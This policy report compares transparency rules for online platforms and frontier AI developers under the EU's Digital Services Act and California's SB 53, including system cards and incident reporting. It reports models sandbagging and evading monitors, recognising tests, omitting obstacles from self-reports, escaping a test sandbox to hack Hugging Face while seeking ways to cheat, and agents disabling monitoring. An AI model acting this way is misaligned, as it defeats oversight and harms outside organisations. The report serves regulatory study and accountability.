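At the end of 2025 the European Commission supervised 22 very large platforms and two very large search engines. It reported that this supervision took the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff over the year, or fewer than six per service. Two thirds of the staff time came from contract agents.

Steger and Khan (2025), two members of the European Parliament who oppose the DSA, cited a plan to double the number of people working on it from 100 in 2024 to 200 by the end of 2025. Their question to the Commission, *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*, also cited a Commission figure of 150 for January 2025. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 138, which covers only time spent on the supervisory tasks that platforms' fees pay for, averaged over a year in which new staff arrived gradually.

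The Commission still wanted 60 more people for its enforcement unit that spring, including data scientists and lawyers (Euronews, 2025). It recruited 80 over the year, 26 of them for its offices in member states, but they started later than planned. Money wasn't the obstacle, since the Commission spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had forecast for supervision.

A staff shortage is a weak explanation for why the statistics went unread. Trujillo and his two co-authors compared the reports with the database using public data, and the Commission pays contractors for expertise on the database. The shortage better explains slow progress after somebody notices an odd figure, because officials then have to question the company, study its internal documents, consider its defence and prepare a decision that can survive in court. Platforms are willing to litigate. In March 2026 the Commission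 was defending 11 court proceedings over its supervisory fees alone. Jóźwiak compares the Commission's DSA work with its competition case over Google Shopping, which took almost seven years to reach a decision.

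## Capability reports by frontier AI developers

Platforms report mainly on decisions they have already made, but frontier AI developers report on what a model could do, which no log file records. They usually do this in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, its dangers and how the developer tested it. Developers also publish safety frameworks that set out in advance which abilities they would consider dangerous and how they would respond. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary then.

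### What developers must report, and to whom

California has since made part of this practice compulsory. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its reporting duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The first three rows of the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The last row covers the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act.

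| Document | Main contents | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (California) | Danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers, security, response to incidents | At least one review a year | The public |
| Transparency report (California) | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside testers' role | At each release | The public |
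| Summary of internal-use risk (California) | Catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Model Report (EU) | Results of the risk assessment, and safeguards | At release, with later updates | The European Commission's AI Office |

A developer can use its system card as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires. The risk assessments concern catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The definition also requires that the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

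SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test or set a maximum level of danger. Developers choose their own thresholds in a framework they write, and must then comply with it. They can change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and the fine is up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company with these duties, whereas a fine under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of turnover.

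The confidential summaries matter because a model can be dangerous before its release. When OpenAI was preparing its GPT-6 Astra model, it judged that its own rules required safeguards even for use by its staff, and it paused non-compliant work until that work met the rules. An official who read only system cards would not learn about such a model until the public did.

The laws in New York and Illinois follow California's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. But it also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate, so for now the state relies more on trust than on verification.

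In the EU, OpenAI has promised to consider every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It won't treat an update as necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI released new models in June, July, September and November 2026, so the last exception could apply quite often.

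### The missing loss-of-control rating

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian law in May 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines three tiers of capability for every category except manipulation.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them in any category. Midas objected most to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment.

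OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because OpenAI had designated the newer document as its framework under the California law and, according to Midas, the older one contains no assessment of loss of control.

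The missing tier makes little difference for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its older framework because, given suitable tools, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack many well-defended systems with nobody directing each step. The newer framework defines its top tier in nearly the same way, so anyone who read the announcement already knew how dangerous OpenAI considered Astra in this respect.

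Readers can't work out Astra's loss-of-control tier in the same way. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Astra was instructed to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes get through sabotage tasks unnoticed. "Sometimes" may fall short of "reliably," so Astra could plausibly belong in either tier. OpenAI hasn't published a tier for Astra or said whether it assigned one.

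So Midas has a weak case if it means that OpenAI never examined the danger, but a much stronger one that OpenAI should have published a rating. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their framework, including the results. If OpenAI rated Astra but didn't publish the result, it may have violated that requirement. If it never rated Astra, it may have violated its own framework, in which it wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk. The Attorney General could begin a case by comparing two public documents, without knowing which violation occurred.

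By contrast, the state would need access to the model, skilled testers and an agreed threshold to prove that Astra is dangerously hard to control. Germany faced a similar choice with Facebook, where officials could show that a complaint count was incomplete without judging any posts.

OpenAI still has a defence in its own wording. It promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable," and it called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments, which a court might not read as a promise to publish a tier. OpenAI could argue that the pages on monitoring in Astra's system card are the required summary under another heading. This seems reasonable as to format, but a reader still doesn't learn what OpenAI concluded.

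A breach is much harder to prove when the promise depends on what a model can do. In February 2026, Midas accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to prevent behavior such as acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's answer that it needed them only for models that could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

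OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this kind of autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI's reading is right, the Attorney General can't settle the case from the documents and has to prove that the model had the disputed capability.

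The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed, so outsiders may never learn whether a complaint led the state to question OpenAI. Employees may be the state's best source on whether OpenAI carried out a particular assessment, and SB 53 protects those responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

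The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, said it requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A developer that adds "where practicable" to every commitment is harder to sue than one that makes firm promises, even if the second is safer. Vagueness protects platforms less under the Digital Services Act, because a careless risk assessment is itself a breach.

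A company also takes on some legal risk when it defends itself publicly. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that exemption doesn't excuse failing to follow the framework.

### What a capability score leaves open

A test shows what testers got a model to do, which may be less than it can do. Testers can draw out more of its abilities with better instructions, tools or repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a test system on each try, testers who allow one try will report a success rate of 2%, while testers who allow 50 independent tries will see it get in about 64% of the time. Both rates are correct, but the second matters more to a determined attacker. In its framework,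 OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

A defence also looks less safe when an attacker can try repeatedly. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in outside material such as a web page, up from 96.23% for the model OpenAI compared it with. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 98% against the other model. For attacks in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers over a conversation, OpenAI did report success rates by number of attempts, which is far more useful to a regulator than a single percentage.

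Scores also depend on whether testers left the safeguards on. For many of the tests in Astra's card, OpenAI removed the outer layers of protection that users encounter, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that detect dangerous requests. This is a sensible way to find out what happens when those layers fail, but it doesn't measure how much harmful help people could get from the finished product.

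SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much safeguards can change test results. Before the release of OpenAI's next flagship, the biosecurity organisation tested several versions of the same underlying model. Some had full production safeguards, one had the biological classifiers switched off, and one also had the model's own biological safeguards removed. One benchmark asked for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on orders for genetic material. Every version with production safeguards refused, but an early version without classifiers rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

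OpenAI could therefore have reported a refusal rate close to zero or of 100% for the same task and nearly the same model. A regulator would want the figure with full safeguards to assess ordinary misuse, but would want the figure without the classifiers if it worried that attackers might get past them, and would then need to know whether that figure came from the early or the updated version. SecureBio had 18 days from gaining access to deliver its final report, with only a week left after OpenAI sent the updated versions. The exercise is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release. But if SecureBio had published only the final refusal rate, outsiders would not have known that anything had needed fixing.

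Comparisons between models have a further weakness, because OpenAI built some of its tests from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Those models were bound to do badly on these tests, so a newer model will probably score higher even if it is no better. OpenAI explains this in the card and reduced the problem in its fixed set of jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts from an attacker program that it hadn't used in Astra's training. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its tests and grading methods change.

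OpenAI revised Astra's card several times in its first month. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. It also updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and added Astra's results on the new versions. The change log gives dates and reasons, whereas X disclosed less when it replaced its moderator counts in 2024. Still, anyone who cites a score from the card needs to note the date.

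The last gap is between a test score and the decision it is supposed to inform. OpenAI doesn't treat any single test result as proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Some of its tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score on them doesn't establish that the model has it. The company instead makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. This is defensible because benchmarks measure the real danger only indirectly, but it makes the conclusion hard for a regulator to check, since two careful people could interpret the same scores differently.

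A developer may also release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI released Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity with additional safeguards. According to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review, GPT-6.2 Astra also reached that level and is the first released model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting this. The admission is more credible than a reassurance would be, but it does less harm to OpenAI than admitting to missing illegal posts does to a platform, because a reputation for very capable models also attracts customers.

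### Tests that models recognise

Documenting a test thoroughly doesn't help much if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish between the two, and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

If a developer's old model misbehaves in 40% of test scenarios and its new one in 4%, the new model may behave better, or it may only have become better at spotting tests.

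If it misbehaved in 40% of the scenarios it took to be real and never when it suspected a test, and it suspected one 90% of the time, its measured rate would be

40% × 10% = 4%

If the new model behaves better only because it suspects a test, its behaviour outside tests would be no better than the old model's. A model that suspects a test may also behave no differently, so signs of suspicion don't prove that a low rate is false. But the fall from 40% to 4% isn't enough on its own to tell whether the new model is safer or more suspicious.

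A model can also score low because it holds back. GPT-6.2 Astra did this without being detected when OpenAI told it to. Astra's scores on some biological tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz raises the possibility that it was holding back, though more out of a general worry about models doing so than because of these scores. SecureBio also found mixed changes rather than a clear jump on its own biological benchmarks, but a model could hold back in outside tests too.

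A low score on a dangerous task may therefore reflect refusal rather than inability. The difference matters a great deal if an attacker can avoid the refusal by describing the task in a way that seems harmless, and less if the model would refuse the attacker too.

Some safety results, like platforms' removal counts, depend on both how often something happens and how often anyone notices it. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra's system card also reports that it is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If two models each misbehaved 200 times and a monitor caught half of the first model's cases but only a quarter of the second's, the second would receive half as many flags without behaving any better.

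OpenAI has other grounds for thinking Astra is better behaved, including tests in which it more often respected security limits and stayed within its instructions. The successful evasions in the card came mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they don't show that it hides misbehaviour unprompted. A regulator could ask OpenAI to plant known examples of misbehaviour in the tasks and report what share its monitors caught for each model. That share, the equivalent of recall, would make the two flag counts much easier to compare.

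GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion depends on how much the model's awareness affected its behaviour, which can't be determined from the scores. The new model was also more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its own work.

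## Incident reports by frontier AI developers

An incident report describes something a model has already done, so it depends less than a capability report on how the model behaves in tests. California's SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Within the law's first year, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, but California said the law didn't require a report.

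### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes reality and causes harm.
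3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Only the fourth clause can apply before anyone is harmed. The first clause doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights until someone has been killed or injured.

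SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition in its protections for employees who report dangers. In that version, which FindLaw reproduces, the first clause also covers damage to property, and all four clauses also apply to general-purpose models below the frontier threshold. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the company does not have to report.

### Deadlines and secrecy

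A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule is of limited use as a warning because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and started interfering with a hospital's computers, this wouldn't be a critical safety incident under the third clause until a patient was harmed. Before then, the 24 hours would begin only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth clause describes.

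Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. If a model causes a reportable incident on 1 July and the developer notices at once, the report is due by 16 July. If the developer doesn't notice until 20 July, it has until 4 August. The law doesn't define discovery, so a developer that overlooked obvious signs could argue that the reporting period hadn't started.

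The report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to explain the cause or what it has done to prevent a repeat. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

Members of the public can't obtain the reports through California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share them with legislators, the Governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) listed this secrecy as one of the law's weaknesses. Some of it is justified, because an early report might describe a security hole that the developer hasn't yet fixed.

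Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then there is no official public count of reports. The office's page about its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to submit a report but doesn't say whether any developer has.

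A total of zero in the first summary would be hard to interpret. It could mean that there were no critical safety incidents, that developers failed to notice them, or that developers decided what they noticed didn't qualify.

### Other incident-reporting rules

The American Enterprise Institute notes that New York and Illinois have their own rules on incident reports. The EU's Code of Practice also has its own.

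| Rules | Legal force | Main difference from California |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Compulsory | Developers have 72 hours to report, not 15 days |
| Illinois' law | Compulsory | Outside audits, which could uncover incidents a developer missed or kept quiet |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm; serious cybersecurity breaches have their own deadline of five days |

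The EU's separate category for cybersecurity breaches matters most for the events of July 2026, because a breach can be serious without injuring anyone.

### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face hack

That month, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into a production database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (City & State PA (2026)). They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

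The hacking of Hugging Face lasted for days. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was under control and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The table compares the known facts with each clause.

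| Clause | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | Death or bodily injury; apparently also access to a frontier model's weights |
| Catastrophic harm | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
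| Loss of control | The models left their test environment and OpenAI didn't notice | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The models got past OpenAI's controls | Clear evidence that they did so by deceiving OpenAI |

The hack seems to meet every condition of the third clause except injury, so OpenAI would have had to report it if it had physically hurt even one person.

It is less clear whether the fourth clause applies. It exempts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. Models that can break into an outside company without human direction also plausibly show an increased risk of catastrophe.

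The remaining possibility is deception, but a model that escapes through a flaw in its test environment may get past the developer's security without deceiving anyone. Cheating on a test is deceptive, but the state would have to argue that a test counts as one of the developer's controls. A lawyer could make that argument, though it isn't an obvious reading of the law.

One of the models was unreleased, but this made no difference because the definition covers any frontier model. The state's form also includes a question specifically about internal use.

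A later disclosure seems to fit the fourth clause better. According to the state's lawsuit, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exemption for tests is less likely to apply because this happened in internal use. OpenAI might still argue that the agents hadn't deceived anyone or that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't see whether OpenAI filed one.

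The number of incidents reported depends largely on how an incident is defined, as with Facebook's complaint count in Germany. California says OpenAI told it of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing. OpenAI has also notified 100 outside organisations about its models' misbehaviour. The two figures measure different things because one loss of control can affect several organisations or none. The Hugging Face hack is not counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, even though it prompted investigations in several states.

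### What the states used instead

At first, the states had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August, one of them, Alabama, announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

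California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. By then OpenAI had disclosed much more. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the other incidents included unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. OpenAI said it notified organisations if its models had bypassed their security, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed their websites or services.

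On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the case rests on two older areas of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the public's safety or rights. Neither claim depends on whether the hack was a critical safety incident.

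The deception claim resembles the states' cases against Meta, which also compare a company's public assurances with what it allegedly knew. Bonta argues that OpenAI promised strong safeguards while testing models that it knew ignored instructions, cheated and hid their misbehaviour. The lawsuit also alleges that, in the weeks before the hack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped. If so, the company could have discovered the problem much earlier.

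Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from them and return money that people and organisations lost. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum for a single violation is 400 times as high. But a court might find far more than 400 violations if it counted every misleading statement or every person affected, as a New Mexico jury's finding of 75,000 violations by Meta suggests.

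OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and an independent one it had commissioned, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The first point has some merit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. But even if every company has trouble controlling its models, OpenAI could still have misled the public about how well it controlled its own.

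The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI cooperated. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But the count of more than 80 losses of control came from what OpenAI officials told Bonta's office. The state got that figure by asking directly, and SB 53's reporting rules might never have produced it. These remain allegations, and the court will have to decide whether OpenAI's answers were as poor as the state says.

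The federal response is harder to follow. Press reports on 30 September described a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Smalley's account of California's lawsuit six weeks later mentions Florida's earlier case against OpenAI and several private cases, but no federal one. In the meantime, OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House on a nonbinding framework that includes internal oversight and independent audits.

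### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development.

OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. If developers had to report incidents that meet this definition, they would have to report the Hugging Face hack, because the definition doesn't require injury. The word "could" might also extend the requirement to failed attacks.

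But the definition has two large gaps. It wouldn't cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring unless the agent also threatened an outside party. It also wouldn't cover a model that took a hospital's website offline without exposing confidential information. A few weeks after asking the state for this definition, OpenAI was using wider criteria to decide when to notify affected organisations, and those criteria included making a service less available.

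State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the choice of a narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and after the hack Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original draft. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. These included some incidents in which a model acted without a user's request.

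In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

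The last power makes early reporting more important, because a state can't usefully order a developer to shut down a model if it hears about the danger 15 days later. The Governor's announcement doesn't specify a new threshold or deadline, so legislators still have to settle those details. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

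The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, published a week before the recommendations, also says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Singer and colleagues say deciding which reports need attention first is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of those colleagues, Michael Chen, now works at the office that receives the reports.

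### Arguments against a lower threshold

More reports would mean more work for the state. Suppose developers filed 2,000 reports a year, of which 20 described serious dangers. At half an hour per report, reading them all would take one official 1,000 hours, or about seven months, and the state could afford that salary.

Following up the reports would be harder. If the official recognised 18 of the 20 serious cases but also wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the office would have to investigate 117 cases, of which only about 15% would be serious. The office therefore has good reason to plan how to sort reports before lowering the threshold. The argument for keeping the present threshold is weaker, because the office might then not hear about most of those 18 cases until somebody was hurt.

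A wider reporting duty could also favour the largest companies. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required a significant amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, an executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI welcomes this. But most of the expense comes from monitoring models and securing the systems they run on, and filling in a short form about an incident the developer already knows of would add little. California could lower the reporting threshold without adopting everything OpenAI proposed.

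Another objection is that the law might set the wrong definition too early. Singer and colleagues argue that governments can entrench ineffective policies by acting too soon, but can leave people exposed by waiting. This dilemma is a stronger argument against fixed safety standards than against reporting, because reporting gives legislators evidence for later decisions. Still, a bad reporting definition can last a long time. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

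OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack without a wider duty to report, but that is weak evidence that no such duty is necessary. OpenAI decided when to announce the hack and what to include, and the victim could have gone public. A developer has less reason to disclose an escape that nobody outside the company has noticed.

The most serious objection is that developers who look harder for misbehaviour will find more of it, and may seem more dangerous than careless competitors. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI already cites the company's October announcement about agents disabling monitoring, and research it published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to investigate less or publish less.

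Confidentiality reduces this problem, because a company isn't publicly embarrassed by each report it files. It doesn't remove the problem, because the Attorney General, who sues developers, can see the reports. A legal duty to report makes withholding an incident riskier, but only if the state has some chance of discovering it.

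## How frontier AI reports should be designed

Before California passed its law, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) derived six principles for AI reporting from platforms' reports. According to the paper, platforms' reports already gathered information in one place, gave it a clear structure and, at their best, explained the context of each figure. The other three principles, which address common faults, are that someone other than the company should choose what goes into a report, that all companies should report the same items, and that each should explain how it calculated its figures.

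One proposal for these reports has 100 items, ranging from the sources of training data to how often users break a developer's rules. A developer that wants to withhold an item should still list it and, if possible, say why. Under that rule, OpenAI's reports on its recent models would have had an empty row for loss of control.

The EU's template for platforms, adopted nine months later, follows most of these principles, so the reports of February 2026 are a reasonable test of them. The template did get platforms to publish recall. But Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms, and the companies apparently tested their software on very different posts. Explaining how a test was run doesn't make its results comparable with those of other tests. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of Google comparing its Gemini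 model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test. Gemini was given 32 worked examples and reasoned step by step, while GPT-4 was given five and did not. A reader who knows this can distrust the comparison, but still can't tell which model is better.

None of the six principles requires anyone to check the reports, although the paper acknowledges that platforms rarely allow such checks. Outside checks mattered most in the cases that led to fines. The platform record also gives little reason to want all 100 items, since the most widely published figure, the number of removals, played no visible role in any case.

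### Deciding what to count

A regulator should define the unit of counting before the first report is due. Germany's case against Facebook depended on what counted as a complaint, and the same problem arises with AI agents. If 50 copies of an agent exploit one flaw in an afternoon, a developer could report one incident or 50. The regulator could count this as one incident and require the developer to report the number of agents and the number of affected organisations separately.

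The CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material, is an example of reporting with an unclear unit. Companies that become aware of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. The reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI." In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports.

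Bloomberg revealed in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had scanned material from the public web before training its models on it, and reported possible matches with known abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who recounts the episode in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, had already found that companies ticked the generative AI box for many reasons. A press release for a Senate bill had also repeated the mistake of treating the reports as being about AI-generated images.

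Nearly all of these reports were false alarms. Amazon says it filed 1,098,047 reports from training data in 2025 and confirmed only 4,376 after human review, a precision of 0.4%. It retracted the rest. Amazon had deliberately set its software to flag doubtful matches. That makes sense for cleaning training data, because a developer loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless picture, but it is a poor way to choose what to send to the police.

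NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports also contained neither the image nor its digital fingerprint. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that Amazon wouldn't have enough information to make the reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that there were very few reports of AI-generated material now looks too reassuring. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million AI-related reports for the year, of which Amazon filed 1.1 million. But more than 182,000 others involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. In another 133,000, nobody could tell how AI was involved, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Separate boxes for training data, generated images and attempts to generate them would have made readers less likely to overestimate or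 underestimate the amount of AI-generated material.

Police had trouble with these reports well before Amazon's scans. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, published by the Stanford Internet Observatory in April 2024, drew on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society. It found that the difficulty of ranking reports was a bigger problem than their number. Two reports might each describe a person uploading one image, and only an investigation would show that one of those people was abusing a child. Reports were more useful if they included the file, the time, and information about the offender and victim, especially the internet address used for the upload. At the time, companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, so they had often deleted it before police asked for it.

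A form for AI incidents needs similar details:

- the model and version, and whether it was in testing, internal use or a customer's hands
- what the agent could access and which outside systems it reached
- when the incident began, when the developer found it and how
- whether a person has checked the report

The developer should also have to keep the logs until the regulator says it can delete them. With California's much shorter form, an official would have many of the same problems as the police.

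NCMEC also tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it has named 12 companies for which more than half of the reports didn't show where the offence took place. Three of the 12, including Amazon's AI division and xAI, sent much better reports in early 2026. Bloomberg's story may have contributed as much to the improvement as NCMEC's complaints.

### Incident rates and detection

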